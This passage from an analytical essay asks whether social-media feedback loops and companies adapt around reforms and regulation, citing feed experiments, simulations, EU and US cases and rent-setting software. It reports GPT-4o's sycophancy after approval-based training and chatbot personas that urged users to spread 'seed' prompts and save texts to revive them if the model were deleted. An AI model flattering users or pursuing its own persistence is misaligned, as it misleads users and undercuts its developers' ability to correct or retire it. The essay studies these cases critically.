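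Facebook's later decision to show less news is a better example of a reform that held. According to *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025), news became less visible on the platform between 2021 and 2024. In January 2025 Meta announced that it would show more political content again to people who wanted it. Users, publishers and rivals had not undone the reform before then. It lasted about as long as the managers wanted, which again supports the view that the company, or the people who run it, controls the loop.

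### Trials with real users

Randomized trials can show what would have happened without a change, which leaked documents cannot. The largest took place during the 2020 US election, when Andrew Guess and other academics worked with Meta to move some Facebook and Instagram users to a chronological feed for about three months. In the results, published in 2023, these users saw different posts and spent less time on the platforms, but their political attitudes and feelings about the other party did not measurably change. Two related trials, which hid reshared posts and reduced posts from like-minded sources, also had no notable effect on attitudes. Talia Stroud and Joshua Tucker, who led the academic side of the project, said in the University of Texas at Austin's *First Findings Shed Light on Role of Social Media Algorithms* that they didn't know why. Three months might have been too short,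 or the platforms might already have had their effect over many years.

It would be a mistake to call this resistance, because if the ranking had never caused the polarization, removing it would not reduce polarization even if the rest of the loop were passive. The experiment on X by Gauthier and colleagues gives a more specific reason to expect some persistence, since people kept following accounts that the algorithm had led them to. The chronological feeds of people who had switched to the algorithmic feed contained about 60% more posts from conservative accounts than those of people who had never switched.

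In that case, part of the old outcome survives through the users, which fits Cristianini and colleagues' view that users are parts of the machine. But a follow list only stores the effect of past recommendations. If a user unfollowed the activists, nothing in the list would bring them back, so the outcome's persistence is no sign that the system is pursuing it.

The fall in engagement matters more for a company's choices. *Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms*, by Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin, describes a 2018 internal presentation in which a Facebook employee wrote that usage drops immediately wherever the company disables ranking. A platform that made the chronological feed its default would probably lose some of its users' time to rivals. Competition can therefore explain why companies rarely adopt this reform, even though no trial has found that the loop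 undoes it.

Other researchers have looked for changes with fewer drawbacks. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (2025), Smitha Milli and colleagues compared what Twitter's engagement-based ranking showed people in early 2023 with what they would have seen in chronological order. The ranking favoured angry political tweets and tweets hostile to the other side. Users said these made them feel worse about their political opponents, and they did not prefer the political tweets the algorithm had picked. Ranking tweets by what users said they wanted reduced the hostility, though possibly by showing users more tweets from their own side. The researchers didn't keep anyone on this alternative ranking to see what would follow.

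Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues changed people's feeds on X in an experiment published in *Science* in 2025. They used a browser extension, so they did not need the company's permission. For ten days during the 2024 election campaign, the extension moved posts expressing hostility to the other party or contempt for democracy up or down the feed. Moving these posts down warmed people's feelings towards the other party by about 2 degrees on a 100-degree scale.

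In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) extended the method to Facebook, Reddit and X for six months. They randomly assigned 9,386 people either to the platforms' usual rankings or to one of five alternatives. One alternative promoted compassionate and well-reasoned posts, another also demoted insults and outrage, and a third added news from a politically balanced list of sources. The other two replaced political posts with ones that challenged stereotypes or were likely to appeal to both parties. Taken together, the five alternatives reduced the gap between people's feelings about their own party and the other one by 1.5 degrees. The effect is small, but the gap in the United States has grown by only about 0.6 degrees a year.

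The altered rankings reduced active time by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit, but increased it by 0.32 on X. X's own ranking was therefore not the best possible one for keeping people on the site, since outsiders improved on it by promoting friendlier posts. So competition for users' time does not rule out reform, at least on X. Users did report slightly worse experiences, mainly with the added news and the posts that challenged stereotypes.

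Stray and colleagues suspect that six months was long enough for users to adjust fully, since people in the industry think this takes about three months. But the trial did not change the rest of the loop. Publishers had no reason to write differently for a few thousand people with a browser extension, and the platforms kept training their models on everyone else. Stray and colleagues expect a platform-wide change to work better, because creators would start making posts that suit the new ranking. Facebook could have made the same prediction when it began favouring comments in 2018. Whether creators help or hinder a reform depends on how easily they can imitate what the ranking rewards, which this kind of trial cannot measure.

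### Simulations in which everyone adapts

A simulation can change the feed for everyone at once. In *Can We Fix Social Media?*, Larooij and Törnberg (2025) simulated a small platform with 500 users, each played by a language model and given a background from an American election survey. At each of 10,000 steps, one user could write a post about the news, repost something or follow someone. The users soon sorted themselves by party. About 10% of users had more than 75% of the followers, and 10% of posts got 90% of the reposts. More partisan users had slightly more followers (a correlation of 0.11).

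Larooij and Törnberg conclude that these problems can arise without a recommendation algorithm, but their basic platform had a simple one. Half of the ten posts each user saw came from accounts the user didn't follow, and in choosing these the software favoured posts with many reposts. Their chronological version is a better test because it removes this preference. Inequality in follower counts fell from 0.83 to 0.51 in that version, on a scale from 0 (everyone has equally many followers) to 1 (one user has them all), so the ranking had caused much of the inequality. But users still mostly followed their own side, and partisan users had even more influence than on the basic platform.

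None of the other five changes solved all three problems either. Promoting empathetic and well-reasoned posts reduced the sorting by party the most, but it concentrated attention on fewer posts. Showing people more posts from the other party had almost no effect, because they kept reposting their own side.

In this simulation, the old outcome persists through users, because there are no managers to refuse a reform, no rival platforms and no ranking model that learns. Users see new accounts through reposts, follow some and repost them in turn, so what they react to also determines whom they see later. This is close to what Critch means by a robust process. The basic results stayed much the same when Larooij and Törnberg had two other language models play the users. That is weaker evidence of robustness than it seems, since all three models learned from similar text and may share stereotypes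 of how Democrats and Republicans behave.

A model based on real behaviour gives more hopeful results. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (Pisani, Gravino and Prevedello, 2026) uses retweets of Italian politicians and news outlets from 2018 to 2022 to estimate separately what users saw and how they responded, and then simulates a chronological feed. In every month, the chronological feed spread people's attention over more accounts and made audiences less segregated, but modestly reduced engagement. Warning people about misinformation, or prompting them to think about accuracy, left segregation almost unchanged.

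The two simulations disagree partly because they hold different things fixed. Larooij and Törnberg let users build the whole follower network from nothing. Pisani and colleagues start from existing habits and take the politicians' and news outlets' posts as given, so nobody in their model can respond to a new ranking by writing angrier posts, as people did when Facebook's reform went wrong. Their forecast is therefore more believable for the first month after a reform than for the second year. They also looked for a change that would increase engagement and variety while reducing segregation. The one they found improved variety and segregation only about a tenth as much as the chronological feed did.

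Researchers at Meta and elsewhere have begun to use such simulations to choose between reforms. In *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (2026), 13,835 simulated users engaged with news more when the software moved news to the top of the feed than when it added more news or had celebrities endorse news. The simulation ran for only 20 steps, which is long enough to compare first reactions but probably too short to show whether the old outcome comes back.

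All of this assumes that a loop has a stable outcome to return to, which may not be true. In *Emergent Instabilities in Algorithmic Feedback Loops*, Burghardt and Lerman (2021) simulated 4,000 users and 200 items. At each step the software recommended one new item to each user, recorded whether the user chose it, and retrained. When it always recommended the item it predicted the user was most likely to choose, the same item could be popular in one run and unpopular in another. Chance differences early in a run changed the training data and therefore later recommendations, much as early downloads influenced later ones in MusicLab.

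Nothing in a loop like that steers it toward an outcome. A reform might seem to fail, or to work brilliantly, only because the platform was in an unusual run, and observers see only one run of a real platform. Burghardt and Lerman also found a reform that the loop did not resist. When the software sometimes recommended items at random, popularity became more stable, predictions became more accurate, and users chose more items on average. The random recommendations gave the model data it would never have collected by recommending only the items it ranked highest. This result is evidence against the idea that loops in general defend an outcome, though it has little bearing on a company that adjusts the software to reach a target.

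### Two attempts to change GPT-4o

Chatbots offer a sharper contrast, because OpenAI twice withdrew a version of the same model within four months, and users reacted very differently.

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, that caused it to flatter people and endorse bad ideas. In two posts soon afterwards, the company explained that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down, and that this and other changes had weakened the signal that limited flattery. The update had done well in A/B tests. Some expert testers had said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update anyway. After public complaints, it began to restore the earlier version on April 28.

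The loop had produced what one would expect from training on approval, and users in the tests had liked the result, but OpenAI's managers were still able to reverse it in a few days. The model did nothing to preserve itself, and competition, if anything, favoured the reversal, because the flattery had become a public embarrassment. This outcome best fits the view that the company is the agent. If a loop trained on approval protected whatever earns approval, the change should have been harder to reverse. But OpenAI only restored an earlier version, which users had also helped to train, so the episode does not prove that OpenAI could have removed flattery altogether as easily.

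The second attempt went differently. On August 7, 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT's menu. Many users protested that they had lost a collaborator or a friend, and campaigned online under the slogan "keep4o". Within about a day, chief executive Sam Altman said paying subscribers would be able to use GPT-4o again. The following week, OpenAI made GPT-5 warmer in tone and said that sycophancy had not increased in its tests.

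This time the old part did return, and some of its character passed to its replacement. Users complained, and managers gave way because they wanted to keep them as customers. Of these cases, this one best fits Cristianini and colleagues' view, since the people attached to the software acted to preserve it. But companies faced this kind of protest long before chatbots. In 1985 Coca-Cola replaced its recipe, received many complaints, and brought the old drink back within three months, and nobody concluded from this that the drink and its drinkers were an agent. The users of GPT-4o knew what they wanted and said so, and their own goals are enough to explain the campaign.

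The model still mattered, because its manner had helped make people fond of it. They also had longer to grow fond of GPT-4o, which had been available for more than a year, than of the flattering update, which lasted only a few days. This resembles the follow lists on X. The longer a system runs, the more lasting effects it has on people, and the more people will object to its removal.

The campaign delayed the change by six months. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026, and said that only 0.1% of users were still choosing it each day. That figure understates the model's appeal because people on the free version couldn't choose it, and ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, so even 0.1% is a lot of people. Users protested again, but this time the company went ahead. By then it had moved almost everyone else to newer models, so it had much less to lose. The same managers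 yielded only when the protest threatened their business, which is easier to explain by the company's interests than by any power of the loop to defend itself.

### Personas that users spread

*The Rise of Parasitic AI* (2025), by LessWrong forum writer Adele Lopez, collects cases that look more like a system defending itself. In these cases a chatbot, most often GPT-4o, took on the persona of an awakened being that talked mystically about spirals and recursion. Some users came to see themselves as its partner. They posted its manifestos, argued for its rights and shared prompts, which Lopez calls "seeds", that could bring out a similar persona in other people's chatbots. They also saved texts meant to recreate the persona if a company changed or deleted the model.

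If this account is right, what persists is a pattern of text that moves between models with people's help, rather than the company or the trained model. A persona that persuades its user to post seeds will appear in more conversations than one that doesn't, so selection can favour persuasive personas even if none of them plans anything. Chain letters spread in the same way. They have no goals, but the ones that promise good luck to people who copy them outnumber the ones that don't.

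There are good reasons for doubt. Lopez found her cases through public posts, so her collection favours personas whose users like to post. We can't use it to estimate how common such personas are, or how many users tried a seed and got nothing interesting. Similarities between the personas may come from the model, which tends to drift towards certain themes in long conversations, or from users who had read each other's posts. And a chatbot that asks its user to save it may only be playing a part in a story the user began.

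The retirement of GPT-4o can help separate some of these explanations. If the personas came mainly from that model, they should have become rarer after February 2026, even among people who had saved their texts. If the texts carry the pattern, people should have been able to revive it in other chatbots, and a seed that worked well on GPT-4o should also work better than an ordinary mystical prompt on a model that has never been exposed to it. Showing that a persona has a goal would require stronger evidence. The persona would have to change its methods when a company blocked one of them, for instance by suggesting a way to save it that its user had not thought of. It would also have to do this reliably with users who had given no hint that they wanted it to survive.

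## Whether feedback loops adapt around regulation

A law usually forbids a method but not the goal behind it. Suppose a country bans autoplay, and viewing time falls but then recovers because the feed has started sending more notifications. That recovery would be a stronger sign of agency than most of what followed the voluntary reforms. A follow list on X can preserve an old outcome without pursuing it. Reaching that outcome by a new means is much closer to goal-directedness, because something has to find the new means.

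A system can adapt around regulation without being an agent. In the late 1990s coca growing fell steeply in Peru and Bolivia, where governments were destroying crops and intercepting shipments. It rose in Colombia, so the total area under coca changed much less than the area in any one country. Buyers wanted the leaf, other farmers could earn money by growing it, and nobody had to plan the move. Volkswagen's engineers, by contrast, wrote software for its diesel cars that recognised an emissions test and ran the pollution controls fully only during the test. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides. In both cases the forbidden outcome continued by a new route, but only Volkswagen's engineers designed the route for that purpose.

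So there are three things to check in each case:

- **Recovery:** did the outcome that the rule targeted come back?
- **New route:** did it come back by a means that people adopted because of the rule?
- **Planning:** did any office, such as a legal department or a product team, choose that means in order to restore the outcome?

A planned route around regulation supports the view that the company or its managers are the agent. An unplanned one would fit Critch's self-sustaining process, Cristianini and colleagues' social machine, or a trained model with its own goal. We would need further evidence to tell these apart.

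The second check is easy to get wrong because a platform that runs hundreds of experiments constantly finds new ways to raise engagement, many of which it would have found without the law. The best evidence is therefore a change that appears only where the law applies. This comparison also suits Kenton and colleagues' definition of an agent, because a fine changes an action's consequences in one place but not another.

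### Consent banners

European law requires websites to get consent before storing cookies they don't strictly need, such as those advertisers use to follow people between sites. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, raised the standard for consent. *We Value Your Privacy ... Now Take Some Cookies* (Degeling, Utz and colleagues, 2019) found that the share of popular European sites with a cookie notice rose from 46% to 62% between January and May 2018.

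Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023), in *Privacy and Market Concentration*, measured tracking by counting the outside technology firms that more than 27,000 sites connected their visitors to. The number fell by about 15% just after the law took effect and returned to its earlier level by the end of 2018.

After the GDPR, websites used consent banners to keep tracking people. *Dark Patterns after the GDPR* (Nouwens, Liccardi and colleagues, 2020) examined 680 British sites that used the most common banner software. Only 11.8% met three minimal legal conditions: they had no pre-ticked boxes, did not treat silence as agreement, and made refusing as easy as accepting. In a small experiment reported in the same paper, moving the reject button off the first screen raised consent by 22 to 23 percentage points.

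This was planned in some places but not in others. IAB Europe, the advertising industry's trade association, published a standard system for collecting consent a month before the law took effect, and specialist firms marketed their banners partly on how many people would click "accept". But many site owners just installed the default design. Someone who tests two banners and keeps the one that more people accept will also end up with a hidden reject button, without intending to mislead anyone.

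One part of the recovery was almost certainly unplanned, and it involved nothing one would want to call a goal. Aridor, Che and Salz (2023), in *The Effect of Privacy Regulation on the Data Industry*, used data from a firm that tracks shoppers on travel sites. The number of people the firm could observe fell by 12.5%, but those who remained became easier to follow and worth more to advertisers. They think many of the people who refused consent had previously protected themselves by deleting cookies, which made one person look like a series of new visitors. Losing these people made the data cleaner, which made up for some of the lost advertising revenue.

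Enforcement changed cookie banners. In January 2022, France's data protection authority announced fines of €150 million for Google and €60 million for Facebook because refusing cookies took more clicks than accepting them. That spring, Google began adding a "reject all" button across Europe. Ignored refusals remain a problem and are harder to see. For *Automated Large-Scale Analysis of Cookie Notice Compliance* (2024), Bouhoula, Kubicek and colleagues used software to click through the notices on 97,000 sites. Of the sites that let people refuse, 65.4% probably collected their data anyway. In September 2025, the French authority fined the clothing retailer Shein €150 million, partly because its site kept using cookies after people refused them.

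The 2024 figure comes from a snapshot, and some of those sites may have installed their software badly, so these findings don't establish that sites responded to regulation by moving tracking from the design of the banner to the code behind it. Thousands of separately managed sites that earn money from tracked advertising arrived at much the same designs. This looks more like the coca trade than like Volkswagen, although the trade association gave the sites a good deal of help.

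### Meta's "consent or pay" offer

Meta's advertising in Europe is a much clearer case. Facebook and Instagram earn most of their money from ads chosen using personal data. EU law requires a legal basis for using that data, and Meta has changed its approach to meeting this requirement several times.

| From | Meta's approach | What regulators or courts did |
|---|---|---|
| May 2018 | Personalised ads are part of the contract with the user | Ireland's regulator fined Meta €390 million in January 2023 |
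| April 2023 | Meta has a "legitimate interest" in showing them | The EU's Court of Justice rejected this in July 2023 |
| November 2023 | Users consent, or pay from €9.99 a month for no ads | The European Commission fined Meta €200 million in April 2025 |
| November 2024 | Users can also choose free, less personalised ads | The Commission pressed for changes, which Meta agreed to make in January 2026 |

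The ruling that blocked Meta's second approach also helped lead to its third, the subscription. The court had said that people who refuse should get an equivalent service, "if necessary for an appropriate fee", and Meta cited that phrase when it introduced the subscription.

The 2025 fine was for breaking the Digital Markets Act, which has applied to the largest platforms since March 2024. Under that law, a platform that wants to combine people's data across its services must offer a less personalised but equivalent version to those who refuse. In the Commission's view, a paid version without ads did not meet this requirement. Meta's free alternative came with ad breaks that users could not skip, which gave them a reason to go back to full personalisation. In December 2025 the Commission announced that Meta would let users choose between sharing all their data for fully personalised ads and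 sharing less data for less personalised ads.

All three checks have clear answers. Meta kept showing personalised ads to Europeans throughout, it adopted a succession of new legal grounds for doing so in Europe, and its lawyers and executives chose each of them. This is goal-directed behaviour in the full sense, and the goal belongs to the company. Users only clicked "accept", and the ranking models played no part in the legal strategy. Meta pursued the goal for more than seven years, probably longer than some of its lawyers worked there, which is a reason not to attribute the behaviour to the lawyers instead, as an individualist would.

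The regulators also gained something. In 2018 a European who wanted to use Instagram had no way to refuse personalised ads. By early 2026 the company had committed to providing a free way to do so. Each new approach preserved most of the outcome but gave up some of it, so the rule did have an effect, though slowly and incompletely.

### The European cases on feed design

Regulators have only recently shifted their attention from data to the feed. The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess the risks their services create and take reasonable steps to reduce them. Isola (2026) explains in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* that these duties are separate, and the Commission provisionally thinks TikTok has failed at both.

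The European Commission issued three sets of preliminary findings against TikTok in 2026. The February set, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026), concerned infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and personalised recommendations. Another set, in July, concerned the protection of minors. Also in July, the Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach* (2026) made a similar case against Meta. The Commission asked Meta to turn off autoplay and infinite scroll by default, introduce effective breaks, and make recommendations less dependent on engagement. Either company could be fined up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

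None of these findings is final, so it is too early to look for whether the feedback loops recover after regulation. TikTok called the February findings "categorically false" and promised to challenge them by every available means (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*).

The findings do contain evidence about remedies the companies had already adopted. The Commission thinks Meta's time-management tools are too easy to dismiss to reduce use much, and it reached the same conclusion about TikTok's. A reminder users can swipe away may satisfy a demand for safeguards without reducing viewing time. That isn't the feedback loop adapting around regulation, though, because the reminder never blocked what was already keeping people watching.

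The November findings on TikTok are about "rabbit holes", in which the feed shows someone more and more videos on a theme such as sadness or body image. *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’* (Martin, 2026) reports the Commission's conclusion that refreshing the feed helps only briefly and that tapping "not interested" stops working after a while. To a user, this could easily feel like an opponent that waits and tries again.

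A simple invented example produces the same effect. Suppose tapping "not interested" lowers a topic's score by 10, and watching a video on that topic to the end raises it by 1. If the feed still shows the topic occasionally and the user keeps finishing the videos, ten of them will cancel the tap. The topic returns by the same route as before, without anyone planning it, because the software still learns from viewing time. This counts as resistance at most. It is unknown whether TikTok's system works like this, but the Commission assumes something similar in its preferred remedy, which would base recommendations on what people explicitly say they want instead of how long they watch.

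If TikTok made that change, it would need people to state a preference and could choose how to ask, as companies did with cookie banners. The KIDS Act, which the Commission proposed in September 2026, also has a loophole. As Martin describes it, the proposal would bar platforms from using engagement as the only signal that decides what they recommend to a child. A feed that gave 99% of the weight to engagement and 1% to a survey answer would seem to comply. A regulator could set a minimum weight for signals other than engagement, but it would then need to inspect the ranking system to enforce it.

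Martin reports that the investigators analysed around 20,000 videos and kept their test methods secret so that platforms could not tune their systems to the tests, as Volkswagen did with emissions tests. TikTok has better data than the investigators for judging its remedies. According to an internal review reported by Bloomberg, the company kept about 10% of its users as a control group that did not receive changes meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects. Comparing that group with everyone else would show whether the changes reduced repetition and whether the effect faded.

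### California's limits on minors' feeds

California has gone further than the EU by legislating directly about feeds. Senate Bill 976, passed in 2024, covers "addictive feeds", its term for feeds personalised from a user's past behaviour. *TikTok faces one-hour default teen feed limit in California after court loss* (Rijo, 2026) sets out the main provisions. A platform may not give a minor such a feed without a parent's verified consent. It must limit the minor to one hour a day on the feed unless the parent changes the setting, and it must let the parent make a non-personalised feed the default. From January 2027, platforms must also check whether their Californian users are adults.

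Meta, Google and TikTok each sued on 13 November 2025, arguing that the law violates their freedom of speech. On 5 August 2026 Judge Edward Davila refused to block it, reasoning that a personalised feed mirrors the user's interests and does not express the company's views (Stanciuc, *A California judge just called your feed a mirror, not free speech*, 2026). The companies asked again a week later, with Meta arguing that the restrictions would make its apps "unrecognizable" (MediaPost, *Social Platforms Make New Push To Block Law Restricting Recommendations*, 2026), but Davila refused again. The companies took their case to a federal appeals court, where it was still pending in early November.

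The law therefore applies while the appeal continues, but it is unclear how much the feeds of Californian teenagers have changed. TikTok already gave users under 18 a default limit of 60 minutes a day, but a teenager could get past it by entering a passcode, whereas the law requires a parent's decision. If platforms let parents give permission with a few careless taps, viewing time could recover by a new and planned route, much as tracking did through the banners.

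Teenagers can also get around the law themselves. Until the age checks begin, it covers only users whom a platform knows to be minors, so a 15-year-old who signs up as an adult keeps the personalised feed. If many did so, the outcome would recover without any company planning it. A defender of the social machine could say that the users, as parts of the system, had repaired it. But teenagers lied about their age to get into bars long before feeds existed, and their wish for access is enough to explain the behaviour here too.

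### What the New Mexico judge ordered and left alone

New Mexico's attorney general sued Meta in 2023 over harm to children. In March 2026 a jury found 75,000 violations of consumer law and imposed the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each, or $375 million. Judge Bryan Biedscheid then heard a second phase without a jury and decided that Facebook and Instagram were a public nuisance, comparing them to a factory that pollutes its surroundings. On 6 August he ordered Meta to pay a further $567 million, about a day of its revenue, into a fund mostly for treatment (New Mexico First Judicial District Court, *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree*, 2026).

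For users under 18 in New Mexico, Meta must also:

- limit use to 90 hours a month across Facebook and Instagram,
- stop most push notifications from 10 pm to 7 am, and from 8 am to 3 pm on school days,
- hide the number of likes unless a parent agrees to show it,
- never recommend their accounts to adults they aren't connected to, and
- prevent its chatbots from having romantic or sexualised conversations with them.

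Biedscheid did not restrict autoplay, infinite scroll or the recommendation algorithms, although he found that they contribute to addictive or problematic use. He thought restricting them would probably conflict with the First Amendment and with Section 230, the federal law that protects websites from liability for what their users post. He also thought it would be unfair to damage Meta's business while its competitors, which were not part of the case, kept the same features. He considered the state's requests about the algorithms too vague to enforce.

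The cap of 90 hours a month, or three hours a day, will mainly restrict very heavy users. Meta's internal milestone for Instagram in 2026 was 46 minutes per user per day, or about 23 hours a month. That milestone covers users of all ages, and teenagers may well average more, but Meta could still meet the cap in full while increasing the time a typical teenager spends.

The limits on notifications are stricter, since Meta may send most of them during only eight hours of a school day. But Biedscheid exempted messages from the user's connections. Teenagers' use in New Mexico could therefore fall and then recover because Meta has started prompting their friends to message them. If that happens and the same prompts don't appear in neighbouring states, they would be a new route around the limits, and Meta's records would show whether a product team had planned it.

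Biedscheid declined to order very strict age checks partly because he predicted they would "merely shift users to other, non-party platforms". Total use of social media could then recover even if Meta fully complied with the order. One would expect this from Critch's account of competition.

So far Meta's response has been to bargain and appeal. In April, before the second phase, it warned that it might withdraw its platforms from New Mexico altogether, which the attorney general called a "PR stunt", according to Fortune (2026). Much of the final order came from Meta's own proposals. Huamani and Schuettler (2026), in *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta*, point out that the company has no deadline for introducing the new measures. The five-year period they cover can also pause during an appeal, which the attorney general expects to take "months, if not years", according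 to Source NM. (In October New Mexico also won a $25 billion penalty in a separate case about user data, which Meta has a good chance of reducing on appeal, according to Knauth and Jones (2026), in *Meta has strong chance of getting $25 billion New Mexico penalty slashed*.)

California and New Mexico have ended up with nearly opposite rules. California can currently enforce limits on personalised feeds, but courts have blocked the parts of its law that would restrict notifications and hide likes. In New Mexico, the judge restricted notifications and likes but not the feed. A platform can therefore keep at least one of its main ways of holding teenagers' attention in each state. This result came from different judges, laws and legal claims, but someone who looked only at the surviving features might wrongly conclude that the platforms had planned it.

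### Rent-setting software

Such loops also set prices. RealPage, a Texas company, sells software that recommends a rent for each vacant apartment. Landlords gave it information they would not normally show competitors, such as the rents tenants actually paid and when their leases ended. The software used this to recommend rents to other landlords nearby, and the rents they then charged became new data. The US Justice Department, which sued RealPage in 2024, put the company's share of the market for such software at about 80%.

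The department objected that landlords who should have been competing were in effect setting prices together. RealPage replied that landlords were free to reject its recommendations and that the software sometimes told them to cut rents. In *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals*, Calder-Wang and Kim (2024) found some support for both sides. Buildings that used such software raised rents more than others when the market was strong and lowered them more when it was weak, which is what better information would produce. But the pattern of rents also fitted coordination better than independent pricing, and they estimated that coordination added about $25 a month to the average affected rent. The White House Council of Economic Advisers, using a different method, put the cost at $70 a month in December 2024.

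In a settlement that the Justice Department proposed in November 2025, RealPage agreed to stop using competitors' private data when it recommends rents. It may train its models on such data only if the data are at least 12 months old. It also agreed to change features that made it harder for recommended rents to fall than to rise, and to accept a court-appointed monitor. San Francisco, Philadelphia and Minneapolis had already restricted this kind of software, and New York State followed with a broader law. RealPage sued over New York's law, arguing, as the video platforms had in California, that its recommendations are protected speech.

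The estimates of $25 and $70 describe what the software cost tenants before these changes, so neither measures the effect of a ban. Simply comparing rents before and after a ban would be misleading. Rents in San Francisco, the first city to pass a ban, then rose faster than in almost any other large American city, but AI companies were hiring there and few new apartments were being built. A good study would compare buildings that had used the software with similar buildings in the same city that had not.

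Rent-setting software could provide the best evidence yet of adaptation without a planner. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) simulated a market in which simple learning programs each set a price to maximise their own profit. The programs exchanged no private data and had no instructions to cooperate. They learned to charge more than the competitive price, and to respond to a price cut with cuts of their own before gradually returning to the higher price. If rents in cities with bans fell at first and then rose again relative to comparable buildings, as programs using only public listings learned to follow one another, that would have all the signs of adaptation even though nobody had planned it. But real housing markets have many more sellers than the simulation did, which makes such coordination harder to sustain.

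### Rules that worked

Some rules seem to have worked as intended. In April 2024 TikTok launched a version of its app in France and Spain that rewarded people with points for watching videos. The Commission opened an investigation, and TikTok suspended the rewards within days. In August it made a binding commitment to withdraw them from the EU and promised not to launch another programme that would circumvent the withdrawal. Few of the other rules cover workarounds in advance like this. The case was easy, though, because the programme was new and TikTok had little to lose by ending it.

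Britain's Age Appropriate Design Code, which platforms had to follow from September 2021, affected established products. In the months before, YouTube turned off autoplay by default for users under 18, TikTok stopped sending teenagers notifications late in the evening, and Instagram made new teenage accounts private by default in many countries. The timing suggests that the code contributed to these changes, though the companies did not always credit it. Litigation can also lead companies to change their products before a case ends. Biedscheid found that Meta had significantly improved its protections for adolescents during New Mexico's case, and he ordered it to keep them.

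These are changes in features, and it is much harder to say whether they reduced the harm that prompted them. Sonia Livingstone, a professor at the London School of Economics, told Huamani and Schuettler that the combination of design features makes the difference, so the evidence against each one will look weaker when researchers test it alone. This complicates the check for recovery, because an outcome can persist without the system adapting. If a platform turns off autoplay and viewing time hardly changes, infinite scroll may already have been enough to keep people watching.

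### Whether this is just what companies do

One could object that most of this section describes ordinary corporate conduct. Tobacco companies, carmakers and banks have fought regulation in court and lobbied against it, and they did so without recommendation algorithms. Appeals are also a legitimate part of making law. Courts blocked four parts of SB 976, and a company that persuades a court to strike down an unlawful rule has not evaded it.

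The objection is right about litigation and lobbying, but these mostly fail the checks anyway, because delaying a rule preserves the old outcome by the old means. Conduct like Meta's changes of legal basis also has ordinary precedents, such as companies that rearrange their subsidiaries whenever a government closes a tax loophole. But those precedents support the company view, because List and Pettit would expect a well-organised firm in any industry to find another way to its goal when a law blocks the first.

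To show that the platform and its users together are the agent, we would need a different kind of case, in which the software and users find a way around a regulation and the company does not. Even when users join in, the company may have organised them. In March 2024, as a congressional committee prepared to vote on a bill that would force TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or see it banned, TikTok showed many of its American users a message urging them to call their representatives. Their calls overwhelmed some congressional offices, but the committee approved the bill by 50 votes to none. The users acted together to defend the platform, but TikTok had written the message and put the call button on their screens.

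## Who answers for what the loop does, and where to intervene

At a court hearing in June 2026, California's lawyers cited a girl who lost consciousness after a "blackout challenge" video, which dares viewers to choke themselves until they faint, reached her feed, according to Stanciuc. In a case like hers, somebody posted the video, other children watched it to the end, engineers trained a model to find videos that people watch, and the model predicted that she would watch this one. The person who posted it may be another child. Everyone else may have contributed too little, or known too little, to deserve much blame for such a serious injury.

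Philosophers call a harm a responsibility gap when no person seems blameworthy enough for it, given how serious it is. Some argue that these gaps will remain until we hold agents larger than a single person responsible.

### The argument from responsibility gaps

The standard example is the Herald of Free Enterprise, a car ferry that sank in 1987, killing almost 200 people. An inquiry found that the operating company was sloppy from top to bottom, but nobody was held legally responsible to a degree that matched the deaths. List (2019) explains in *Group Responsibility* that the law required a guilty individual, so the finding about the organisation had no legal effect.

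In his later paper on AI, List adapts a definition from the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich. There is a responsibility gap if:

- something that can act, but that we do not hold responsible, does a certain thing,
- nobody else is fully responsible for it, and
- a normal person who did the same thing would be responsible.

The first condition distinguishes the ferry company from a storm, which can kill as many people but does not act.

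Storrs-Fox gives the example of Britain's National Health Service, which treated thousands of patients with contaminated blood products despite knowing the risk of infection was significant. Doctors, managers and politicians all made mistakes, but many had a small part in the scandal, worked under pressure or understood little of what was going on. He thinks only the state as a whole was fully culpable.

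List argues that members answer for what a group does only if they knowingly carried out its decisions, authorised them as directors or owners do, or designed the organisation. Their shares of responsibility need not add up to what one person would bear for the same act.

On the invented platform with 200 experiments, for example, no engineer did much harm, because each change made viewers only slightly worse off. But somebody had the design role of writing the rule that only engagement counts. The gap in responsibility is therefore smaller than it looks when we consider only the engineers, though some of it may remain if the person who wrote the rule had no reason to expect that changes that raised engagement would make viewers worse off.

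A gap does not prove that a group is responsible, as List points out. If an unforeseeable crush of pedestrians injures people in a town centre, and neither the pedestrians nor the police did anything wrong, there may be nobody to blame. He therefore requires a responsible agent to be able to judge right and wrong and act on those judgments, to have reasonable access to the relevant information, and to control its choices. A company with a compliance department and an ethics committee can meet these conditions. People can give such a company a moral reason to change its feed, and it can answer with its own reasons.

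A platform and its users together have no decision-making body that could consider an objection, so they fail the first condition even if Cristianini and colleagues are right that they form an agent. The same is true of Critch's self-sustaining processes. The argument from responsibility gaps therefore gives some support for holding a company responsible, but none for holding a feedback loop responsible.

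### List's rule for high-stakes AI, and a reply

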